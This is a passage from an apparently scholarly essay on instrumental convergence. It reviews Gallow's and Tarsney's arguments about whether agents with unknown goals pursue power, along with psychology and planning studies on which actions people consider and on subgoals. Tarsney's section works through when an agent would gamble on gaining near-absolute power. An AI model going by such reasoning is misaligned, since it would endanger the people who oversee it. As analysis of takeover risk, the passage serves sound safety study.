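*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) extends the comparison of benefit and time spent to AI agents that operate software through its windows and buttons. Reasoning, calling tools, collecting evidence and checking results all add to the time such an agent takes, and the agent may have to act on the software just to observe something. Similarly, the man running errands has to make a phone call, itself a goal-general action, to find out whether the key cutter is open. The time he spends examining a candidate is then also time spent on a detour.

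### Agents with random desires

Two philosophers support part of this view from another direction. They ask what anyone could predict about an agent without knowing what it wants.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He also imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery. Gallow also argues that having more options is not always an advantage. Choosing among them takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up.

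Gallow then supposes that Sia's desires are random. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies her. These numbers all have the same expected value, are distributed symmetrically around it, and are independent of one another. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second.

With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. If the values she assigns to worlds follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so an act with a certain result is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with $n$ acts, Sia has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$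 chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three acts.

He also finds that, in many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep her current desires than to change them. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. He finds a second bias, towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She will usually wait on the first day, for the same reason that staying in town came out ahead of catching the last bus under most rankings of the three endings.

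This does support keeping options open, but the example has no penalty for waiting or for comparing the prizes. A fee for each day's wait would weaken the bias. The bias can also favor risking death. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option and stop, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play. He adds that the more likely option may still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

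The proof about pairs of acts is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because two complete plans can be equally likely to win a direct comparison even when most of the best plans begin with the same step. Suppose a carpenter can make 10 pieces of furniture without a power saw and 90 others with one. A carpenter with random tastes is equally likely to prefer either of any two pieces. But if fetching the saw takes no effort, the carpenter's favorite of all 100 will require it 90% of the time.

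In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow acknowledged that Sia is biased towards gaining power because more plans begin that way, but also biased against it because those plans leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a decision of this kind. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite his paper, say researchers are still investigating exactly how strong the convergence arguments are.

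His assumption that Sia's feelings about different worlds are independent is also doubtful. Someone who wants a cup of tea will probably be about as happy with it in a blue mug as in a green one, but Sia's feelings about the two are unrelated. An ordinary goal can be met in many worlds, so general-purpose means have more ways to be useful.

Gallow's best support for skipping detours is the quart of milk example, where the delay is a definite drawback and the extra resources bring no benefit. His theorems, like the one from Turner and colleagues, don't account for limited search.

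### Options that power does not rank

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also starts from an agent whose goals are unknown. He measures a position by the range of results the agent could bring about from there, including results that depend on chance. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as a general resource such as money might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it and will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

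But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions when there are four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

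An agent that would accept any outcome but one prefers the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome, because it is then certain to be satisfied, compared with a 5/6 chance in the other position. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the other position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No single ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

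Broadly useful actions compete with one another in the same way. Insurance protects against a few bad outcomes, while a specialised tool makes one good outcome more likely. So the rule "consider whatever gives the most power" is incomplete for a planner that can consider only one such action.

But a planner usually knows its own goal, even if an observer doesn't. It can tell whether it needs protection or a better chance of one particular result, and choose insurance or the tool accordingly. The missing ranking limits what outsiders can predict, but it doesn't give the planner a reason to ignore both options.

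Tarsney also points out that gathering information never reduces what an agent can bring about if doing so takes no resources, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved a related result, that such information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The case for skipping is compatible with both results, because its premise is that gathering the information does take resources. At five later subgoals, the benefit of the check on the detour was 0.25, less than the 0.3 it used up.

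Convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, near-absolute power is worth 0.95, and a failed attempt to gain it leaves the agent with 0. The attempt is worthwhile if the risk of failure is below about 58%. If the agent's present position is worth 0.9 instead, the risk must be below about 5%.

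The case for skipping detours covers only small payoffs, so it would not apply to an opportunity of that size. The agent would still have to find a workable way to take the opportunity, which might require a lot of planning. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. He concludes that knowing many goals converge on power may help relatively little in predicting what an agent will do there.

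## What people think of first when they decide

If people first think of whatever has usually been useful, actions that serve many goals should often come to mind, even when they do little for the current goal. These actions should come to mind only when they are useful for the current goal if people start from that goal instead. Psychologists can test this by giving people a problem with many possible answers and asking afterwards which ones they thought of.

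*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest test, with nine experiments. They analysed answers from 3,972 people in the United States. They hypothesised that cached values bring a few options to mind, and that people then plan to work out which of these suits their present goal.

### Why a short list pays

Morris and colleagues first simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses among 1,000 actions. It can look up all its cached values instantly. Working out what one action is worth in the current situation takes 1 unit of time, performing an action takes 25, and the agent has 1,025 units in all. If it evaluates everything, it finds the best action but has time to perform it only once. If it relies on cached values alone, it can act 41 times, though often badly. Between these extremes, it can evaluate only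 the few actions with the highest cached values and perform the best of them.

The best list length depends on how closely cached values match present values. When the match is perfect, evaluating the actions wastes time. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 between the two, the best list had between 2 and 12 actions. Lists drawn at random did much worse, and evaluating all 1,000 actions was never best.

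Rough arithmetic shows why. In the simulation, an action's cached value and its value in the present situation each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the correlation between them is 0.5, the action with the highest cached value is worth about 1.6 on average in the present situation, so an agent that takes such actions 41 times gets about 66. An agent that evaluates five candidates before each action can act only 34 times, but each action is worth about 2.4, for a total of a little over 80. An agent that evaluates every action can act only once, for about 3.2.

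The advantage of a short list shrinks in some conditions. When actions take very little time and cached values are fairly accurate, acting on cached values alone is best. When there are only 20 actions and each takes a long time to perform, evaluating all of them does nearly as well as a short list. Morris and colleagues also left out decisions that people make once in a lifetime, such as where to go to college. Some ambitious ways of gaining resources, such as starting a business, are more like those decisions than like choosing dinner.

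### Dinner after dental surgery

The researchers separated the two kinds of value by using a situation in which actions that are usually good become bad. In Study 1, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it in general and on how good it would be that night.

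Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were rated above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability that night, 49% were rated above the midpoint and 33% below. In a regression with both ratings, general liking predicted whether a food came to mind more strongly than suitability did, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16.

The order reversed when people picked a food from their own list. Suitability strongly predicted their choice, with a coefficient of 5.1, while the coefficient for general liking was −0.32 and not significantly different from zero. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 3% scored below it.

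Study 2 separated the two values further by having people cook for a friend on crutches, who had similar requirements, and eat none of the food themselves. The foods they liked still came to mind, even though their own tastes should have been irrelevant. Study 3 used the dental surgery scenario again and also measured how often people ate each food, since habit might explain the result. Liking predicted what came to mind (0.34) much better than frequency did (0.12).

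These studies rely on people remembering their own thoughts. In a pilot with 599 people, the lists averaged 3.7 foods and grew longer when people had more time to decide, as expected if the reports were roughly accurate. A more serious problem is that nobody knows which foods failed to come to mind. The analysis assumes that people know about as many dishes they like as dishes they don't. If someone likes most of the dishes they can cook, even a random selection would be mostly dishes they like.

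### Twelve months and an irrelevant score

Studies 4 to 6 avoided this problem by using a fixed set of candidates, the months of the year. The researchers gave each month a random number of points, from 1 to 12 in Studies 4 and 5. Participants learned the points by repeatedly choosing between two months and earning what their choice was worth. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers told participants that the earlier points had nothing to do with this task.

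Months with high scores still came to mind more often, but the effect was small. In Study 4, the odds of thinking of a month worth 12 points were about 1.4 times the odds for a month worth 1 point. Study 5 repeated the experiment with an analysis fixed in advance and found a somewhat smaller effect. Once a month came to mind, its score did not detectably influence whether people chose it.

| Study | People | Past value: coming to mind | Present value: coming to mind | Past value: choice | Present value: choice |
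|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dental surgery | 185 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.32 | 5.1 |
| 2, friend on crutches | 90 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.3 |
| 3, surgery and frequency | 105 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| 4, months | 324 | 0.23 | unclear | 0.00 | 3.4 |
| 5, months repeated | 373 | 0.15 | unclear | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| 6, months and frequency | 326 | 0.28 | unclear | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| 7, gains and losses | 1,787 | 0.09 | unclear | −0.02 | 2.9 |

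For the dinners, "past value" means general liking. The coefficients for past and present value can be compared within each stage but not across stages, because the two stages use different regressions. The dinner and month studies also use different regressions at the first stage. The 7.7 in Study 3 fell just short of statistical significance. Some entries are marked "unclear" because the design cannot distinguish whether May comes to mind because of its Y or simply because it is May.

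Study 6 also varied how often people had chosen certain months that were all worth 8 points. They had picked some about 13 times and others about 6 times, but this made no significant difference to which ones they later thought of. Across Studies 4 to 6, the very worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, so extreme values of either kind seem to be memorable.

In Study 7, half the participants learned about months that lost them between 1 and 12 points. Past value predicted what came to mind in the group that gained points (0.15) but not in the group that lost them (0.03). Morris and colleagues suggest that only gains may affect what people think of, or that a tendency to think of good values and a tendency to think of large ones cancelled out.

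*The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) found a similar asymmetry when children and adults learned about a fictional tool whose length affected its quality. Information about only the better lengths changed the first length they thought of, while information about only the worse lengths had no effect at any age. If this holds more widely, actions that mainly prevent losses, such as buying insurance or backing up files, may come to mind less readily than their average usefulness would suggest.

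The last two studies set past value against the present goal. In Study 8, half of 387 participants thought of the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and the other half thought of the one they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than people looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. The group looking for a bad dinner easily rejected the foods they liked, and picked the right food from their lists slightly more often than the other group did. The worry about how many liked dishes people know applies here too, so Study 9 repeated the test with months and 395 participants. It found a similar but weaker effect. The data came from two batches, only one of which showed a significant effect by itself, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

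### When people stop looking

Morris and colleagues treat proposal and selection as separate steps for convenience, but they expect people to alternate between them. Nelle and Cushman tested this by reanalysing the month data from 811 participants in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems* (2022). They found that people tended to stop just after thinking of a good answer. Each one-unit rise in the value of the latest month raised the chance of stopping there by about 7%. If people had fixed their list before evaluating anything, the last month on it would tend to be one of the weaker ones, because the most promising would come first.

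A familiar order can also determine which candidates people consider first, whatever their value. In the same data, 31% of all participants considered January first, compared with the 8% expected by chance. About 14% went through the calendar from January, and Nelle and Cushman excluded them.

When people stop at the first option that seems good enough, they may never consider the actions that rank second or third. The man with six errands may think of a cash machine fairly early, but if he thinks of the pharmacy first and it looks good enough, he goes there without considering anything else.

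### Common as well as good

Whether people think of an action depends on how common it is as well as how useful it is on average. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked people for the first number they thought of for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Other participants estimated either the average or the ideal amount. Both estimates helped predict the first number, but the average (0.77) was a stronger predictor than the ideal (0.18).

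In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called "flubbing". They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it, along with a grade for how healthy each amount was. The first number that came to mind averaged 34 minutes when flubbing was unhealthy and 60 when it was healthy. Participants' estimates of the average time people spent on it differed much less, at 41 and 49 minutes. A model that multiplied an amount's frequency by its goodness fitted the answers better than one that added the two.

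The difference between adding and multiplying scores matters for unusual actions. Suppose one action scores 0.5 for how common it is and 0.4 for how good it is, while another scores 0.1 and 1. Adding the scores puts the second ahead, by 1.1 to 0.9, but multiplying them puts the first ahead, by 0.2 to 0.1. If people multiply the scores when proposing actions, withdrawing cash will come to mind much more easily than a rarer step that would help with just as many goals, such as negotiating an overdraft.

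*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on planning, causal reasoning, moral judgment and other kinds of thought. It concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable, and proposes that this bias exists mainly because it helps people decide. The paper uses the term "general practical utility" for what attracts attention, which sounds very close to serving many goals.

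A later paper by one of the same researchers, *What comes to mind?* (Mills and Phillips, 2022), proposes a different explanation. Mills and Phillips point out that someone asked to think of a crime will probably think of murder before jaywalking, though murder is far worse. They argue that people search a category by whichever features matter most for it, and that value is only one such feature. For zoo animals, danger matters, so dangerous animals come to mind. Across seven categories, the easier people found it to search by a feature, the better that feature tended to predict what came to mind, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was much lower for jobs (0.28) than for chain restaurants (0.91).

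Mills and Phillips (2023) give a fuller account in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*. They add that such items come to mind partly beyond conscious control, and suggest that people search by features that have made items useful to consider. This would explain the dinner results, since liking is an obvious feature to search by when thinking about food. But it gives less reason to expect that people will think first of actions that serve many goals. Someone deciding which errand to do first searches the category of errands, which doesn't include a cash machine, however useful cash may be.

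Ease of recall affects final choices as well. In *Retrieval-constrained valuation* (2021), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 2,811 people choose a favorite in categories such as fruit and fast-food chains, either from a menu or from memory. People chose easily recalled options, such as McDonald's, more often when they had no menu. A model that combined ease of recall with people's preferences accounted for 94% of the variation in choices from memory, on average. Neither factor alone predicted those choices nearly as well.

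### Liking a food and finding it useful

The experiments on dinner and months support the idea that options come to mind according to their past value. They leave open whether this holds when that value is an average over different goals, as the case for goal-general actions requires. A favorite dish is good on many evenings, but always for the same purpose, so its cached value is an average over situations with much the same goal. Cash, by contrast, helps with dinner, the cinema and the bus home.

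The month experiments come closer to testing whether people favor actions that serve many goals, because the second task is unrelated to the first. But the points were arbitrary, and thinking of February was not a means to anything. Experiments in which people choose subgoals on a network of linked places come closer still, because one stopping point can lie on many routes. The dinner question also asked only for foods, so a participant who thought of calling the friend to ask what she wanted, or of checking the fridge, had nowhere to write that down.

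Still, if people cache the values of useful steps as they seem to cache the values of meals, goal-general actions should often come to mind but rarely be chosen. People would think of them because they have helped before, then choose something that suits the present goal better. Neither simple view predicts both results. People looking for the worst dinner keep thinking of their favorites, so limited search does not skip everything that doesn't lead toward the goal. The irrelevant points did not sway people's final choice of month, so a high rank among the candidates is not enough to get an action chosen.

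The dinner studies allow a crude estimate of how much weight the present goal gets when people propose actions. If the coefficients in Study 1 were weights, the goal would have 0.16 out of a total of 0.63, or about a quarter, and Studies 2 and 3 give similar figures. In the ten-goal example, the right specific action overtakes the general one when the goal's weight reaches 2/9, so a planner with these weights would rate the two almost equally. The scales differ too much for the exact figure to be meaningful, but it suggests that people are far from either ignoring the present goal or considering nothing else when they propose actions.

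However, *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reports that people become more likely to choose an option after imagining it, and notes that this could happen even with bad options. If merely considering an action has the same effect, people would choose actions that often come to mind more often than those actions' value for the present goal warrants.

### Plans that pass through a loss

People can also drop a candidate while they are still working out where it leads. Huys and colleagues found this pruning after large losses in their button-pressing game.

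The 46 volunteers played in three groups. The gain was 140 points in every group, but the large loss was 140, 100 or 70. With a loss of 140, pruning did no harm, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. With a loss of 100 or 70, pruning lowered people's scores, but they pruned no less, according to the fitted models. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of abandoning a line of thought was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. The volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains, but this did not account for the pruning.

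However, in sequences of four or five moves, people were more likely to choose the best plan when its large loss came in the first half than when it came in the second. People may therefore be less likely to reject a plan if its detour comes at the start than if it comes several steps later.

Small losses deterred people even less. One position in the game was much like a useful resource, because moving there lost 20 points but the next move could earn 140. When people had at least two moves left, they went there about 90% of the time. Pruning after large losses therefore gives little reason to think that people would overlook a slightly inconvenient step, such as a trip to the cash machine.

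People can also choose badly when a cached value is out of date, as they did at the same position. With only one move left, the large gain was out of reach, and the other button would have earned 20 points. People still moved to the once-useful position about 40% of the time, losing 20 points. There were only two buttons and both were always available, so failing to think of the better one can hardly explain the mistake. Past value seems to have affected the choice itself, an effect that Morris and colleagues did not detect in their experiments. This is some of the best evidence that people may choose a generally useful step when it no longer serves their goal.

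### Paying to keep doors open

People sometimes keep options open even when it loses them money. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a small, varying sum. A click on another door moved the player to that room and paid nothing. In one version, all the doors stayed available. In the other, any door that a player ignored for 15 clicks shrank until it disappeared for good.

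In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players switched rooms 7.5 times when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when they could disappear. They gave up 8% of their possible earnings with permanent doors and 14% with disappearing doors, compared with staying in one room throughout. Some of this switching was reasonable, because nobody had told the players what the rooms paid.

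Later experiments made ignorance a less likely explanation. Telling players that the rooms paid the same on average, or letting them practise first, reduced switching but did not significantly change the effect of disappearing doors. Charging an extra 3 cents for each switch did not significantly change that effect either. Players with disappearing doors also more often entered a room, clicked once and went straight back, using three clicks to learn very little.

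In the fourth experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door whenever they liked. In one version this was free, so letting a door vanish did not reduce their options. They still switched 10.4 times on average, closer to the 12.8 of players who could not restore doors than to the 6.1 of players whose doors were permanent. Shin and Ariely concluded that the players mainly disliked losing a door and cared less about flexibility. If they are right, people may protect an option without having worked out how useful it is, or even having stored an earlier estimate.

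*Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) replicated the basic result in a similar game with 63 students, in which the rooms held slot machines. When the students expected payoffs to stay steady, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a much larger effect when they had heard that a machine would pay less the longer they used it. This was false, but if it had been true, having other machines to switch to would have been valuable. In real life, jobs end and shops run out of stock, so a habit of keeping alternatives available may be more sensible than it looks in the laboratory.

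People also abandon poor options more willingly when differences in payoff are easier to detect. Neth and colleagues cite a nine-option experiment that found this, reported in *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009).

The door game is an exception to "selected seldom", since players repeatedly chose to preserve options at their own expense. But every door led to the same goal, earning money, so keeping one open was less general than saving cash or free time. Players also didn't have to think of the action themselves, because they could see the doors shrinking on the screen, whereas someone planning a Saturday gets no such reminder that the key cutter closes at noon.

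## Whether shared subgoals save planning effort

A planner with limited computing has an extra reason to consider a state that is useful for many goals if aiming for it makes the rest of the planning easier. The saved effort could justify ranking that state high among the candidates even when the state itself brings little reward. Researchers have looked for such savings in simulated agents, in proofs about planning algorithms, and in people navigating networks of linked places.

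### What a stop halfway saves

Suppose a planner has three possible moves at every step and its goal is eight steps away. To plan by checking every sequence of up to eight moves, it must examine 3 + 9 + 27 + ... + 6,561 = 9,840 sequences. Now suppose it knows that a good route passes through a station four steps away. It can examine 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sequences to plan a route to the station and another 120 to plan from there to the goal, for a total of 240, about a fortieth as many. With $b$ moves at each step and a goal $d$ steps away, knowing a subgoal halfway to the goal reduces the number of full-length sequences from $b^d$ to $2b^{d/2}$.

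The planner must know about the station beforehand. There are 81 four-step sequences from the start, and a planner that tried the end of each as a halfway point would examine 120 + 81 × 120 = 9,840 sequences, as many as before. A subgoal that serves only one task therefore saves nothing if the planner has to find it by searching. A subgoal that serves many tasks is more promising, because the planner can find it once and keep using it.

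A station slightly out of the way can also save planning. If the goal is six steps beyond it, the planner examines 120 + 1,092 = 1,212 sequences and walks two extra steps, which is worthwhile if thinking is slow and walking is quick. But if the goal is still eight steps away from the station, the planner examines 9,960 sequences and walks four extra steps, so it both plans and walks more than it would by going directly.

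### One set of subgoals for every task

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) model this trade-off in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. In their example, someone leaves work to post a letter but rarely goes to the post office from there. A café where they sometimes stop before work is easy to get to. If the route from the café to the post office is easier to plan, it makes sense to head for the café first, even if they don't want coffee.

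The model has three levels. At the lowest, a search algorithm finds a route $\pi$ from the present state $s$ to a subgoal $z$. The score for this stage counts both the length of the route, $|\pi|$, and the algorithm's run-time, $t$, as losses:

$$R(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[-|\pi|-t\big]$$

The average is over the routes and run-times that the algorithm might produce. At the middle level, the planner picks the best sequence of subgoals from a set $Z$ on the way to its goal $g$. It can also head straight for the goal:

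$$V_Z^g(s)=\max_{z\in Z\cup\{g\}}\big[R(s,z)+V_Z^g(z)\big]$$

At the top level, the model compares different sets of subgoals. One set has to serve every task in the environment, so its value is an average over tasks, weighted by how often each one comes up:

$$V(Z)=\sum_{s,g}p(s,g)\,V_Z^g(s)$$

Suppose the direct route to the post office takes 10 steps and 40 units of run-time, for a score of −50. Going by way of the café takes 12 steps but only 17 units of run-time for both stages, for a score of −29. The café route scores better despite the longer walk. Whether the café belongs in the set of subgoals depends on how many other trips it improves.

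*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier version of the model, gives the example of a downtown train station. The station is a good subgoal because it is often on or near the best route, unlike a friend's place across town, which matters only for visiting that friend. In a simulated open grid, one well-placed subgoal cut the number of squares searched from 49 to 26 for an algorithm that explored outwards evenly in all directions. It also helped A*, which already uses a heuristic to look first in promising directions, cutting the number from 28 to 13.

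The model's assumptions favor shared subgoals in two ways. It assumes that people use one common set for all their tasks, so it can't show that shared subgoals are better than ones chosen afresh for each task. It also counts the run-time of finding routes but not the effort of choosing among the subgoals in the set. But the model solves each task from scratch, so it leaves out any further savings from what johnswentworth calls stored solutions.

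### Which places people choose

Correa and colleagues compared which places would be the best subgoals under their model and under other theories, using all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. The model's predictions depended on its search algorithm. One version used iterative deepening, which searches one step ahead, then restarts and searches two steps ahead, and so on until it reaches the goal. This repeats a lot of work but needs little memory. The best subgoals under this version closely matched the places with high betweenness centrality.

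Betweenness centrality measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. If $\sigma_{sg}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $g$, and $\sigma_{sg}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, then the betweenness of $v$ is the average of

$$\frac{\sigma_{sg}(v)}{\sigma_{sg}}$$

over all pairs of starts and goals. For example, suppose five shops, A to E, stand in a row on a street, and a lane leads from C to a warehouse, F. There are 15 pairs of places. C lies between the two members of 8 pairs, and B and D each lie between 4. Nobody passes through A, E or F on the way to anywhere else, so these three score zero. A place like C, which connects parts of a network that have few other links between them, is a bottleneck.

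In the experiment, each of 806 people learned one of 30 networks of locations, drawn at random from the 1,676 that suited the design. The locations appeared as icons in a random order around a circle, so people could not infer the connections from distances on the screen. During a trip, they could see only the connections from their current location. They made 30 longer trips, mixed with one-step trips that evened out how often they visited each location. The researchers then asked them which location they would visit along the way on ten trips, and which they would set as a subgoal. Finally, the researchers asked which location people would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again.

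The table shows how much better each measure predicted the answers than random guessing did. Higher is better, and the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Predictor | Subgoal for a trip | Place along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Model with iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Number of visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighboring places | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
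| Model with random wandering | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness was the best predictor for all three questions, ahead of the number of neighboring places. A place with many neighbors leaves many next moves open, so the number of neighbors should have been a better predictor if people had picked subgoals mainly to keep their options open. They seem to have cared more about how many routes ran through a place than about how many neighbors it had.

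How people manage this is unclear. Calculating betweenness exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which is far more work than planning one trip. Remembering which places come up most often would take little computing, but the number of visits predicted people's answers much less well.

The answers are also only indirect evidence of how people planned. When several routes were equally short, the one a person had taken passed through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. People who more often set subgoals tended to take shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with excess length), but skill at navigation may explain both. The instructions had also told everyone that setting subgoals might help.

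Smaller experiments had already found that people notice bottlenecks. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) taught 40 people the layout of a town with ten locations by drilling them on which were adjacent. People then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere while making deliveries. After adjusting for chance, they made one of the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. In a second experiment, ten people marked the locations on a route in any order and tended to start with the bottleneck. In a third, 21 people judged whether a location was on the shortest route, and they answered faster for bottlenecks. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* presents a rival model that reproduces the tendency to consider the bottleneck first.

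A fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Solway and colleagues divide its possible arrangements into three regions, according to where the largest disk is. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one that crossed between regions once and one that crossed twice. Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and 7 mostly chose the one with two. However, in the model in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, the most likely subgoals are states that many short sequences of moves lead to, not the puzzle's bottlenecks. Here, those states tend to be near the corners of the map of possible arrangements.

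People may favor bottlenecks partly for reasons other than saving effort. When Correa and colleagues applied their earlier model to the town with the bus stop, using a search that spread out evenly, planning with a subgoal was never better than planning without one, yet people still chose the bottleneck. A bus stop also lets its users skip steps, so a good place for one isn't necessarily a good subgoal for planning.

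### Subgoals that slow a search down

Some planners get no help from any subgoal. Correa and colleagues tested a random walk, which moves to a neighboring place at random until it happens to reach the goal. Giving it a subgoal halfway across a grid made its search less efficient, because it could easily have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain this more formally in a preprint of the same paper. If $H(s,g)$ is the average number of steps that a random walk takes from $s$ to $g$, then for any subgoal $z$,

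$$H(s,z)+H(z,g)\ge H(s,g)$$

The two sides are equal only if every route to the goal passes through $z$. If three places are all next to one another, a random walk takes an average of two steps to get from one to a second, but four if it has to visit the third first. The earlier calculation, which showed a saving of 9,600 sequences, does not apply here because a random walk doesn't work through sequences systematically.

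The wrong subgoals can also hold back a more capable agent. Solway and colleagues simulated an agent that learned by trial and error to cross a grid of four rooms. Compared with an agent that had no ready-made routines, it learned much faster when given routines for walking to the doorways and much more slowly when given routines for walking into the corners.

The corner routines add choices that the planner must search along with the useful moves. In the example with three moves and a goal eight steps away, suppose the planner has one extra choice at every step, a routine that takes it somewhere useless. Searching eight choices ahead now means examining 87,380 sequences, nearly nine times as many as with three choices. If the extra routine takes it straight to the station instead, the goal is only five choices away, and the planner examines 1,364 sequences, about a seventh as many as with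 the three moves alone.

### Choosing the best routines

A planner could avoid useless routines by working out in advance which ones would help most. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* that this is hard in general. They used the standard definition of a reusable routine from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), which specifies where the routine can start, what it does in each state and when it stops. Most of their results cover routines that start in one particular state and end in another.

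Jinnai and colleagues model a planner that uses value iteration, which starts with rough estimates of how good each state is and improves them in repeated passes. In a simple route-finding problem, each pass carries correct values one step further back from the goal. A routine that leads from a distant state to the goal gives that state the right value in a single pass, and nearby states get theirs soon after. Jinnai and colleagues asked which is the smallest set of routines that lets planning finish within a given number of passes, and which set of a given size needs the fewest passes.

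Both problems are NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to choose the fewest groups from an overlapping collection that together include everyone. Jinnai and colleagues turn any such problem into a map. Each person becomes a starting place, with a path to a place for every group that includes them. Adding a routine from a group's place to the goal lets the starting places of everyone in that group reach correct values within two passes. Finding the fewest routines therefore solves the set-cover problem, which was already known to be NP-hard.

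The result still holds when the routines must serve many tasks and the aim is to keep the average number of passes low, so choosing routines well remains difficult even with a range of goals. Adding routines one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. In one example with six states, the best single routine is not part of the best pair.

An NP-hard problem may still be much easier in ordinary environments, because NP-hardness describes only the worst case. In a grid of four rooms, the best routines started close to the doorways. Routines that started at places with high betweenness, meaning places that lie on many shortest paths, did nearly as well when there were only a few routines. A planner might therefore do well enough with a rough rule such as "aim for the doorway".

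The model leaves out several kinds of computation that matter to a planner with limited computing. It supplies a description of where each routine leads and what it yields, but ignores the work of producing it. It counts passes but not their length, which grows with each additional routine. It also leaves out the effort of choosing the routines. Jinnai and colleagues give approximate methods for that, but they take more computation than solving the original problem. Correa and colleagues report the same difficulty with their own model, in which a brute-force search for the best subgoals takes more computation than the task itself.

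Repeated use can recover that effort. If finding the station took as much work as examining 50,000 sequences, and using it saved the planner from examining 9,600 on each trip, the total savings would exceed the initial work on the sixth trip. A planner that moved to another town after five trips would not recover the effort.

### The utility problem

A planner also has to check whether what it has stored applies to the current problem. Researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, pointed out that such rules must save more time in total than the program spends testing whether they apply. Otherwise the program gets slower as it learns more, which became known as the utility problem. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results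 Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, described a version of PRODIGY that dealt with this by estimating how much time each learned rule saved and how much time it took to test.

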